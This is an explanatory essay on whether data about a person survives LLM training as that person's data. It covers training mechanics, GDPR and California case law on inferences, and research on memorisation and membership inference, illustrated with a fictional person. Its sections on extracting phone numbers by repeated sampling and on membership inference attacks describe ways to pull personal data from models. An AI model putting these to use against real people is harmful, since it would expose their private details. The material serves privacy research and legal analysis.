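# Where a person's data ends and what a model learned from it begins

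## What happens to a person's data when a model is trained on it?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, most of it collected from the web, and a good deal of it about people. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) estimates that the Pile, an open training set, contains 12.6 million email addresses and 278,000 North American phone numbers.

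Some personal data survives training almost word for word. Most of it blends into the model's general knowledge, which includes an ability to guess things about people that nobody wrote down. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), notes that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim, and that this has concerned regulators worldwide since ChatGPT came out. European law gives people rights over data about them, including, in some circumstances, the right to have it erased. To apply these rights to a model, people need to know which of its contents still count as a person's data. A phone number on a web page clearly counts, while a model's general competence in medicine clearly does not, even though thousands of identifiable patients and doctors wrote the text behind it. The dispute is about where between these two cases information stops being a person's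 data.

### How training works

Training software first cuts text into tokens, predefined chunks that are usually smaller than whole words, as Hamburg's data protection authority explains (Hamburg DPA, 2024). A phone number might be split into ten tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's parameters (also called weights) determine these probabilities. Parameters are adjustable numbers that start out random, and a large model has billions of them.

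The software then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and computes an error, called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose the next token is a digit in a phone number and the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. The right digit gets 0.1, and the loss is 2.3. Had the model given it 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. For each parameter, calculus shows which way the loss would move if that parameter rose a little. This set of slopes is the gradient, and the software uses it to shift all the parameters at once:

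new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

Each shift is tiny and averages over a batch of many passages, so a page with a phone number on it affects the parameters together with pages about football and income tax. The process then repeats with the next batch. Meta's Llama 3 was trained this way on 15 trillion tokens, a figure that *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives for comparison with its own, smaller models.

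The shift a document causes becomes part of the model's parameters, and every later shift starts from there. No step in this procedure stores the document itself, and the model would not have room for all its training text. Wei and colleagues trained their largest model on 500 billion tokens, or roughly two terabytes of text, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

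In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through this process. They resumed training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, to the training batches. The probability of the right phrase jumped after an update on a passage, then fell over the following steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. When they repeated a passage ten times, a hundred steps apart, the gains accumulated. The same updates also raised the probability of the fact in a paraphrase and, to a lesser extent, of statements that combined several sentences of the passage. The model therefore retains the wording and learns the content through the same changes to its parameters, which is one reason the two are hard to separate afterwards.

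How much of a person's data a model retains at the end of training depends on how often the data appeared and when. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with added passages, including biographies, that each appeared between 1 and 256 times. When a passage appeared the same number of times, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less strongly than one trained on 100 billion. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised the added passages.

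### Mara Lind and what training leaves of her

Mara Lind, a fictional person, has her phone number on three web pages and her job title on forty. She also wrote a blog post about a drug's side effects. A developer collects these pages, along with billions of others, and trains a model on them. Four traces of her may remain in the result.

One is the phone number, stored nearly verbatim. Nothing else on the web helps to predict it, so the model can only produce it by having retained it. Its three copies amount to only about thirty tokens, or two in every trillion of a training run like Llama 3's. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would output real phone numbers from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. They gave 315,000 prompts to seven older open models of up to 6 billion parameters. The outputs contained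 1.6% of the numbers that occurred two or three times in the training data, and 26.3% of those that occurred 46 times or more. Subramani and colleagues gave a model of 6.9 billion parameters the exact text that precedes a number on its page. It completed about 4% of the phone numbers correctly to the last digit, compared with about 20% of the email addresses. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce any one number like Mara's, but with hundreds of thousands of numbers in the data, it will reproduce some. It will also produce many more that are made up. One of the models that Makhlouf and colleagues tested wrote 939 different strings in the format of a phone number in an average run, and only 15 of them matched a number in the Enron emails.

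The model is more likely to learn Mara's job title, which appears on forty pages. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training data and the probability that the model recalls it correctly. *LMEnt* (2025) finds that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets, and suggests that when a fact appears in training may matter too. It probably also helps that the job title will be worded differently across the forty pages. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on reworded biographies instead of exact copies, it became better at supplying a personal detail from the name alone, at least for the biographies with many repetitions. Knowledge of this kind does not depend on any single page, so the model would very likely still give Mara's job title if any one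 of the forty were removed.

Her blog post leaves something much fainter. Leaflets, trial reports and patient forums describe the same drug, and the post moved the parameters a minute distance in a direction in which all those other texts were moving them anyway. What the model can state about the drug is generalisation, in the sense that it would have learned as much without any one of its sources. (An unusual sentence from the post could still survive verbatim. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorise one fact from a document and fail to memorise another, so one page can leave residues of different kinds.)

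Finally, training leaves a model able to guess facts about a person. Nobody published Mara's income, but a model trained on millions of people's writing has learned how places, jobs and phrasing relate to earnings, and anyone can paste in some of her writing and ask for an estimate. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested models on real Reddit profiles and found that they could infer attributes such as location, income and sex, with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess and 95% within three. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), removing names from a text does little to prevent this, since a landmark can reveal a city.

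A model needs Mara's text as input to make guesses like these, but her pages need not have been in its training data. It is harder for a model to work from what it retained from training. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under random usernames into the training data, then had the model match a description of a person to one of ten usernames. Its best accuracy was 34%, for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% by chance.

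### The legal vocabulary

Most of the terms come from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person, here Mara, is the data subject. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. Here that is the developer that collects her pages and trains on them, and possibly also a company that later builds a product on the finished model. Public data can still be personal, so Mara's job title is personal data even though it appears on forty pages.

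The regulation does not cover anonymous information, which either never related to an identifiable person or has been altered so that the person is no longer identifiable. Information is anonymous if neither the controller nor anyone else could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", so anonymity depends on what people can do with the data in practice. The European Commission has proposed a change under which data would not necessarily count as personal just because it could be used to identify someone. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled in October 2026 on keeping the present definition, while the European Parliament had not yet agreed on a position.

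Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" on any of several grounds. These include cases where the controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose, where the data subject has withdrawn her consent and no other legal ground remains, and where she objects to the processing. Mara never gave consent, and developers who collect web pages often rely on their "legitimate interests" as the legal basis instead, so she would more likely have to object. The right gives way in some cases to free expression, the public interest or a legal obligation to keep the data. Controllers have long applied it to databases, where erasure means deleting a row, but none of the four things left of Mara is a row.

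### Model and system

A chatbot includes a model and other software. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, discusses the distinction between a model and an AI system in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the EU's AI Act, a model is a component that becomes an AI system only when combined with further parts, such as a user interface. Developers commonly add a search tool, output filters and a store of facts about each user.

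If a chatbot prints Mara's phone number, the number may have come from any of several parts of the system. The search tool may have fetched one of the three web pages a second earlier, in which case the parameters may not hold the number. Conversely, a filter can stop the number from appearing (output suppression) without changing the parameters. User memories are a third store with its own rules. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds in ChatGPT, details that users have asked it to remember and information drawn from their past chats. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Still, these are ordinary stored records, which a company can find and delete more easily than information held in the parameters.

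### Four tests for where the line falls

Four tests compete to decide which of the residues are still Mara's.

Under the *source test*, information is Mara's if she supplied it or someone recorded it about her, but not if an organisation worked it out for itself or learned it from other people. The test is easy to apply to a form she filled in, but harder to apply to the web, where other people may have written most of the forty pages that contain her job title. The EDPB distinguishes first-party data, which a controller collects from the data subject, from third-party data, which the controller buys from a broker or scrapes, but it treats both as personal data.

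The *subject test* classifies information by whom it is about, regardless of who wrote it. It is the test closest to the GDPR's own phrase, "relating to". A guess at Mara's income is about Mara even if it's wrong, and the EDPB accepts that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because it is statistically inferred. How far the law applies this reasoning to inferences is disputed. What Mara's post adds to knowledge of the drug is not about her, even though she wrote the post.

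The *retrievability test* depends on whether anyone can get the information back out of the model. The EDPB writes that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that a model is not anonymous if someone could obtain the data by means reasonably likely to be used. Before an authority accepts a claim of anonymity, it should have evidence that nobody can extract the training set's personal data by reasonable means, and that the model's outputs do not relate to the people in that set. The second requirement reintroduces the subject test. A weakness of the retrievability test is that its result can change when somebody finds a better prompt, even if the model stays the same.

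The *difference test* compares the model with one trained in the same way without the person's data. If the two behave alike, none of her data remains in the model in any sense that matters. The twin models of Wei and colleagues allow this comparison for a collection of inserted texts as a whole. Testing each person in a commercial model's training data would take a new training run per person, so in practice one has to estimate the result. The result also depends on exactly which data one leaves out, as the job title shows.

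| What is left | Source | Subject | Retrievability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Three pages about her | Mara | Sometimes | Decisive, if the model retained it |
| Job title | Forty pages, many by others | Mara | Probably | Little for one page, probably large for all forty |
| Knowledge of the drug | Her post, among thousands of texts | The drug | The knowledge, yes; her share of it, no | Close to none |
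| Ability to guess her income | Other people's writing | Nobody, until someone uses it on her | A guess comes out that never went in | Close to none |

If the model will repeat the phone number, the number is Mara's data by all four tests. The tests give the most conflicting results for the model's guess about her income. The guess is plainly about her, and she may well mind it more than a leaked phone number. But a developer could remove every page she wrote or appeared on, retrain the model from scratch, and get nearly the same guess.

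## When does the law treat derived information as still the person's?

Banks were scoring borrowers and governments were writing assessments of applicants long before anyone asked about a language model's parameters. Both were producing new information from facts about a person, and European law had to decide whether that information was also the person's data.

A common way to sort personal data is by how it came into existence. In 2014 Martin Abrams of the Information Accountability Foundation, a research group, proposed a scale with four steps. Mara provides data when she types her phone number into a form. A website operator observes data when it logs what she clicks on. A shop derives data when it adds up her receipts to get her average monthly spending, and it infers data when it guesses from the receipts that she earns about €40,000 a year. (Abrams treated derivation and inference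 as separate steps. In the usage here, an inference is derived data that happens to be a guess.)

The further along the scale the data lies, the less likely Mara is to know it exists, and the more work the organisation has put into producing it. Companies therefore have their best case for calling data their own where people have the most reason to worry about it. The GDPR's definition of personal data applies across the whole scale, but some of the rights that follow from it vary with where the data lies.

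### Content, purpose or effect

The definition requires that information "relate to" a person. The standard test comes from *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) by the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the national data protection authorities until the EDPB replaced it in 2018. Information can relate to a person by its content, its purpose or its result, and any one of these is enough. It relates to them by its content if it is about them, as a medical result is about a patient. It relates to them by its purpose if somebody uses it, or is likely to use it, to evaluate them, treat them in a certain way or influence their behaviour. It relates to them by its result, which the courts now call its effect, if its use is likely to affect their rights and interests, even slightly.

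The value of a house is information about the house, but it is also the owner's personal data when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes. It is not personal data when an estate agent uses it only to illustrate prices in the district. Even if a taxi company tracks its cars only to send the nearest one to each customer, the tracking data may relate to the drivers because it could affect them by showing which ones speed and which are parked.

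The test covers much derived data. The Article 29 Working Party counted a bank's opinion that someone is a reliable borrower as personal data, and added that information need not be true or proven to qualify. It also counted patterns found across a set of prescriptions as data about the doctor who wrote them, even if the patients are anonymous. But each piece of information needs its own analysis. If the minutes of a meeting record what two people said, each person's remarks are that person's data, and neither can claim the whole document.

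This test is so broad that it is hard to limit. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, argued that almost any information in a "smart" environment is likely to relate to somebody by its purpose or effect, and that everything may soon be, or contain, personal data. Taken literally, the effect branch could cover a model's knowledge of the drug Mara wrote about, since a doctor who relies on that knowledge may treat her differently. The Working Party warned against overstretching the rules but preferred to keep the definition wide and apply the rules flexibly, leaving the courts to find a limit.

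### The asylum file and the exam script

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed the concept of personal data in 2014, in *YS and Others*. Three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands asked to see the "minute" on their case, an internal document in which a case officer explains a decision to colleagues. A minute lists facts such as the applicant's name, religion and statements, and gives a legal analysis that may discuss whether the applicant is credible. The Dutch minister released minutes on request until July 2009, then stopped, partly because of the workload and partly because applicants often misread the analyses.

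The Court held that the facts in a minute are the applicant's personal data, but that the legal analysis in itself is not. It reasoned that the analysis is, at most, information about how the authority assessed the applicant's situation and applied the law to it. The Court also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check whether data about them is correct and have any errors corrected, which an applicant cannot do with a legal analysis. Giving access to the analysis would instead serve to open up administrative documents, which data protection law was not designed to do.

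Korff (2014), a professor of international law, objected that the judgment directly contradicted the Working Party's opinion and left people with far fewer rights over data used to take decisions about them. The objection is a good one, because an officer's view of whether an applicant is telling the truth is about the applicant and helps determine whether she can stay in the country. It would therefore relate to her on all three grounds in the 2007 test.

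In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him, and it sent him 17 documents but not his exam script. The Irish data protection commissioner considered that exam scripts are not generally personal data and declined to investigate.

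The Court adopted the content, purpose or effect test and found that the exam answers relate to the candidate. Their content reflects what he knows, the institute collects them to evaluate him, and the result may decide whether he can enter the profession. The examiner's comments relate to the candidate for the same reasons. They also relate to the examiner, whose opinion they express, because one piece of information can be the personal data of several people. The exam questions are not the candidate's data.

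The Court said that candidates still cannot use the right to rectification to correct wrong answers. Whether data is accurate depends on why someone collected it. The institute collected the script to find out what Nowak knew at the time, and his mistakes show that. The script would be inaccurate if, for example, a mix-up had put another candidate's answers under his name, or if the comments failed to record what the examiner thought. The right to erasure may let a candidate have the script and the comments destroyed once nobody can challenge the exam result.

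The two judgments are hard to reconcile. In *YS* the Court considered whether the applicant could have the legal analysis rectified to help decide whether it was personal data. In *Nowak* it held that whether information is personal data cannot depend on the rights that would follow from classifying it that way. It did not overrule *YS*, but cited it as a contrasting case. One way to keep both is to treat a legal analysis as mainly about the law and an examiner's comment as mainly about the candidate. An estimate that Mara earns €40,000 would then be treated like the examiner's comment.

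Later case law supports that reading. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2025) cites a 2023 judgment under which personal data includes all information "resulting from a processing of personal data" about an identifiable person. In another judgment that year, *CRIF*, the Court gave a creditworthiness assessment as an example of such information.

*Nowak* also contains a limit that the Working Party's test lacked. The CJEU wrote that an exam aims to establish the performance of a specific person, unlike a representative survey, which aims to obtain information "independent of that person". The Court made this remark briefly, to explain why exams fall inside the definition, and has not developed it into a rule. Still, it is the closest the case law comes to distinguishing a person's data from what an organisation learns from many people's data. A respondent's answers presumably relate to her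 for as long as someone can link them to her, while the percentage in the published survey does not.

### What data gives away, and to whom

Unlike *YS* and *Nowak*, where someone had already written the assessment down, *OT* (2022) concerned an inference that could be drawn even if nobody had yet drawn it. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded establishments to declare their private interests, most of which the authorities then published online. The declaration included the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner, from which a reader may be able to deduce the person's sexual orientation.

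The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of sensitive data, including data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The CJEU held that publishing data from which someone could indirectly learn a person's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. Although "concerning" suggests a more direct link than "revealing", the court did not treat the two words differently, because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

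A controller can therefore hold sensitive data without drawing, or wanting to draw, the inference that makes it sensitive. The Court did not say how reliable that inference has to be. This matters more now that language models can guess personal attributes from ordinary Reddit posts, because as their guesses improve, more text can reveal such attributes.

The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) dealt with who must be able to identify a person for information to count as their personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, verified the identities of former shareholders and creditors and invited them to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a name. Five participants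 complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the lower EU court annulled the EDPS's decision.

On appeal, the CJEU held that the comments related to the people who wrote them. It reasoned that personal opinions express a person's thinking and so are "necessarily closely linked to that person", which meant the EDPS did not also need to examine the comments' purpose or effect. This widens the test considerably for anyone who writes, because on this reasoning a comment about a bank's valuation relates to the commenter as well as the bank.

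Whether the commenter was identifiable depended on who held the comments. For the SRB, which kept the key to the codes, they remained personal data. For Deloitte they might not be, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor work out the authors by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. A means of identification does not count if the law forbids it, or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, takes its name for this position from the fact that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. (The European Commission's proposal to amend the definition of personal data builds on this part of the ruling.)

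The relative approach has limits. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because the CJEU judged that duty from the SRB's own position when it collected the data. And if a controller gives data to others who have reasonable means of identifying someone, the data is personal for them and, indirectly, for the controller. A company that releases anything to the public therefore cannot consider only what its own staff could find out. How this applies to a model's parameters is a separate dispute.

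### How far each right reaches

Not every right over personal data extends to inferences. The right of access, in Article 15 of the GDPR, does cover them, and the EDPB's 2023 guidelines on access list credit scores and health assessment results among the data a controller must hand over. The right to data portability, in Article 20, lets people take their data to a competitor in a machine-readable form, but only data they "provided". The Working Party read this to include observed data, such as the heart rate a fitness tracker records, and to exclude whatever the company works out from it. Portability also applies only where the controller relies on consent or a contract, so Mara could not use it against a developer that scraped her pages on the basis of legitimate interests.

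The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes a similar distinction for connected products such as cars and watches. Users can get the data their product generates, but the act's recitals exclude information inferred or derived from that data through additional investment, for instance by a proprietary algorithm. This exclusion protects the manufacturer's investment and has little to do with whom the information concerns. If Mara's car records her braking, she can ask for the readings under the Data Act but not for the manufacturer's score of her driving. She could still ask for the score under the GDPR, because the Data Act leaves her GDPR rights intact.

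The right to rectification is harder to apply. Under the Working Party's guidelines on profiling, revised in 2018, the rights to rectification and erasure apply to both the data that goes into a profile and the profile itself. In the guidelines' example, a doctor's surgery uses a computer that places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The classification is not necessarily inaccurate if he never develops the disease, because it stated only a likelihood, though he may add a statement of his own. By the same reasoning, an estimate of Mara's income can be €15,000 too high and still correctly record what the model estimated.

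The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if they are drawn from other kinds of information listed in the Act and the business uses them "to create a profile about a consumer". The California Attorney General concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) that businesses must disclose even the inferences they generate internally, whether the underlying information came from inside the business or outside it. The law firm Reed Smith, in *CCPA’s “right to know” includes inferences drawn from personal information*, notes that businesses do not have to disclose trade secrets when they do so. A company may therefore have to tell Mara that it has classified her as a high earner without explaining how it reached that conclusion.

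The profile condition makes California's rule narrower than the European one, under which an inference that is about someone counts whatever its purpose. The state's general right to deletion is narrower still, because it covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. Mara can thus learn of an inference that she has no right to have deleted. (Data brokers in California have a separate and broader duty to delete.)

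| Right | Data that Mara provided or others observed | Inferences about Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Access (GDPR) | Yes | Yes |
| Rectification (GDPR) | Yes, judged by the data's purpose | Yes, but a wrong guess may be an accurate record of a guess |
| Erasure (GDPR) | Yes, if a ground applies | Yes, if a ground applies |
| Portability (GDPR) | Yes, under consent or a contract | No |
| Access to product data (EU Data Act) | Yes | No |
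| Right to know (California) | Yes | Yes, if used to build a profile |
| General right to deletion (California) | If collected from her | Not if the business generated them |

Software vendors often reserve the right in their contracts to keep "aggregated" or "derived" data from a customer's use of a product, and to improve the product with it. Such a clause may bind a hospital and the firm that runs its records system, but the patients have not signed it, and the label does not change whether the data relates to them. An average over ten thousand patients will usually be anonymous, although the Article 29 Working Party warned that a statistic can identify someone in a small group, such as the only doctor in a town of 6,000 people. A risk score for each patient is also derived data, but it is personal. Under the GDPR, a vendor that keeps such scores for its own purposes becomes a controller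 and needs its own legal basis.

### The case for a right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that inferences are "economy class" personal data, less well protected than other personal data although they may do people more harm. They read *YS* and *Nowak* to mean that the Court sees data protection as a way to check the inputs to a decision and leaves the quality of the reasoning to other areas of law. Where no other law sets standards for that reasoning, as with many private companies, a person can find out what a company has concluded about her but may have no way to contest it.

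Their remedy applies to high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, the controller would have to show why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could also challenge an inference after it was made. For example, a lender that wanted to estimate income from the style of someone's blog posts would have to justify both the estimate's error rate and the use of writing style to judge borrowers.

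One objection is that existing law can already do much of this. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle applies to opinions as well as facts. Since then the CJEU has also moved some way towards what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted. In *SCHUFA* (2023) it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, and so bring the related safeguards, if lenders draw strongly on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) it held that a woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the contested information to a court or authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. These rulings give people explanations and safeguards around the decision,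 but they do not require the inference to be reasonable.

The proposal also asks regulators to judge which inferences are "acceptable", and people disagree about that. Insurers and lenders, for example, make money from statistical judgements that their customers would often call unfair. Purtova worries that each additional duty becomes more burdensome as more information counts as personal data. She was not replying to Wachter and Mittelstadt, but her worry is relevant to their proposal. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences reduces this problem, but people would then argue about which inferences are high-risk.

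The proposed right is also harder to apply to language models, because it assumes a controller that decides in advance to draw a certain kind of inference. With a chatbot, the user who pastes in Mara's writing, not the developer, decides to infer her income, and the GDPR does not apply to people acting for purely personal or household reasons. The proposal works far better against a lender that builds the same model into its application process. There it has the advantage of regulating the inference where it can harm her, regardless of how the model became able to make it.

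### The doctrine applied to Mara

Mara's phone number and job title are clearly her personal data. In *Lindqvist* (2003), which the Article 29 Working Party quotes, the Court held that referring to people on a web page and identifying them, for instance by their telephone number or information about their working conditions, is processing of personal data. It doesn't matter who wrote the page, so EU law follows the subject test in deciding what is personal data, and uses something like the source test only for particular rights such as portability. If a chatbot makes up a phone number and presents it as Mara's, that is her personal data too, since personal data need not be true. She would have a strong claim to rectification, because nobody can reach her on the wrong number.

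Under *EDPS v SRB*, the opinions in her blog post relate to her as their author, even though they are about a drug. If the post suggests that she took the drug, then under *OT* it probably also counts as data about her health, although the GDPR relaxes the extra protection for sensitive data when a person has manifestly made the data public herself. A model's general knowledge of side effects, learned from her post and thousands of other texts, resembles a survey result, and the remark in *Nowak* suggests that such information is no longer about her.

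The cases do not establish when an opinion becomes general knowledge. Suppose Mara was the only person to report a certain side effect, and the model repeats it without naming her. Whether the output was still her personal data would depend on whether anyone could reasonably trace it back to her, and a web search for its wording might be enough.

Once someone has estimated her income, the law clearly treats the estimate as her personal data. It is about her, a lender would use it to evaluate her, and it could lead the lender to refuse her a loan. She can ask the lender for access to it and, where a legal ground applies, for its erasure.

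The law is much less clear about the model's ability to make the guess. All these cases concern information that already existed about somebody, in a file, a script, a declaration or a comment. *OT* comes closest to covering an ability, since the Court considered what a reader could deduce, not what anyone had deduced. But the declarations in that case named the people concerned, whereas the model need not have been trained on any information about Mara. Before anyone enters her text, it is hard to identify any information that relates to her. Erasing the estimate therefore leaves the ability in place. If the lender deletes the figure from her file but keeps her application letter, it can produce much the same figure again. To prevent that, she would need to object to the processing itself.

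## How do researchers tell memorisation from generalisation?

Computer scientists distinguish memorisation, the information a model retains about particular training examples, from generalisation, which is what the model would have learned even if any one of those examples had been left out. The distinction is much like the one the CJEU drew in *Nowak* between an exam and a survey. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, and the same phone number can count as memorised under one definition but not under another.

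### Reciting the text

The most common test checks whether a model will reproduce its training text. A researcher splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. If the model continues with the exact suffix, the passage counts as memorised. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token, so the test gives a single yes-or-no result for each passage.

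Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, misses passages an ordinary user could obtain. In one of their examples, Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right. The true next token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and did not return to the original text. When the model instead picked at random among the more probable tokens, as chatbots usually do, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, or about one success in six tries.

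Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes or no with a probability. Let q be the chance that the model produces the exact suffix in one try, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token in turn. Then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a model is given the text that precedes Mara's phone number on her page, and it assigns each of the number's ten tokens a probability of one half. Then q is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so a user who tries once will almost certainly not get the number. A user who tries 1,000 times will get it at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 3,000 tries raise that to 95%. The user will also get many wrong numbers, but can check them by dialling. Hayes and colleagues set no general limit on n, because a risk that is tolerable for a stock phrase may not be for personal data.

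Both versions of the test require knowing the prefix, and both can count a text as memorised when the model merely predicted it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model that has learned arithmetic may correctly answer a sum it has never seen. They trained small models on web text with all duplicates removed, then tested them on both training passages and unseen ones. As the training set grew, the models reproduced a smaller share of the training passages, until they reproduced them no more often than unseen ones. With the largest training sets, the models were therefore predicting the passages that seemed to have been extracted from them.

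A better test needs a baseline for how predictable the text was anyway. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out! Erasing Sensitive Memorization in Code Language Models*, took theirs from computer code outside the training data, where the models they studied still got between 41% and 54% of next tokens right. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compared a suffix's probability after its own prefix with its average probability after many other prefixes from the training data:

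ratio = P(suffix | its own prefix) ÷ P(suffix | a random prefix)

If a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the ratio may be low, because the model is fairly likely to write "John Doe" in many contexts. Mara's phone number would have a very high ratio. In the largest Llama and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual definition failed this stricter test. So did about 40% of the sequences in a benchmark where each one occurs only once in the training data. These shares are rough because they depend on the chosen threshold. The researchers also checked the ratio against actual retraining for only 50 naturally occurring sequences, in a small model, and found a correlation of 0.71.

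### Training without the record

The ratio uses one model to estimate what another model, trained without the passage, would have done. A leave-one-out comparison trains that other model. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of an example as

P(model gets it right | trained with it) − P(model gets it right | trained without it)

These are probabilities because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If models trained with an example get it right 80% of the time and models trained without it get it right 10% of the time, the score is the difference, 0.7. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised above some fixed value, such as 0.5. An example stating the capital of France would score close to zero, since a model would learn that fact from other examples.

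Feldman wrote the definition for classifiers, which assign labels to things such as photographs. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted it to text by measuring the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly. They trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, because training a pair of models for each document would have taken too much compute. Each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from the other 300, so they could score every document using the same 400 models.

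Unusual documents scored highest, such as a news report entirely in capital letters, which scored 0.65. Ordinary reports of specific events scored lower (one scored 0.28), and articles that a financial website had generated from a template scored about 0.04. Documents that were very hard to predict also scored low, because even models trained on them predicted them poorly.

Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas extraction becomes more likely with more copies. Suppose a model can recite Mara's phone number 80% of the time, and removing one of the three pages that contain it from the training data would reduce this to 70%. Each page then scores only 0.1, and a researcher could conclude that the model has memorised none of them. Removing all three pages together would reduce the rate to about zero, giving a score of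 0.8. Researchers must therefore decide what to leave out before they can apply the definition, and for a person's rights the natural unit is everything about the person rather than a single page.

A leave-one-out score also takes a lot of computation, and it measures how a training procedure behaves on average, not how the particular model a company has released behaves. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained models of about 112 million parameters for 60 passes over the data, far more than developers of large models use, so their scores do not apply to a commercial chatbot.

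### Membership inference

Sometimes researchers only want to know whether a record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider who can query a model may be able to tell. One of its examples was a set of hospital discharge records, where merely being in the data is sensitive. Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest method is to guess that a record was a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

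Some texts have a low loss simply because they are easy to predict. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this through a likelihood ratio:

P(this score | record in the training data) ÷ P(this score | record not in the training data)

The tester estimates both probabilities by training substitute models with and without the record. Carlini and colleagues also argued that such tests should be judged by how many members they find while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members, rather than by average accuracy. Suppose a developer used 100 out of 10,000 pages, and a test flags half of the members and 5% of the rest. It flags 50 pages correctly and 495 wrongly, so about nine in ten of the flagged pages are not members. The attack by Carlini and colleagues found ten times as many members as earlier ones at low false-positive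 rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that this attack is much less effective and reproducible in realistic conditions than earlier results suggested.

A correct positive result shows that training left a detectable trace of a text, but it reveals little about what the model retains. Morris and colleagues found cases where a test based on loss identified training texts almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 where guessing would score 0.5, yet they could not extract a single passage.

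It is also hard to show that a positive result is correct. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that a writer would have to show a judge the test's false-positive rate, which is the chance that it would flag her text if the developer had trained the same model without it. To measure that, she would have to retrain the model without her text, and she has neither the training data nor the money.

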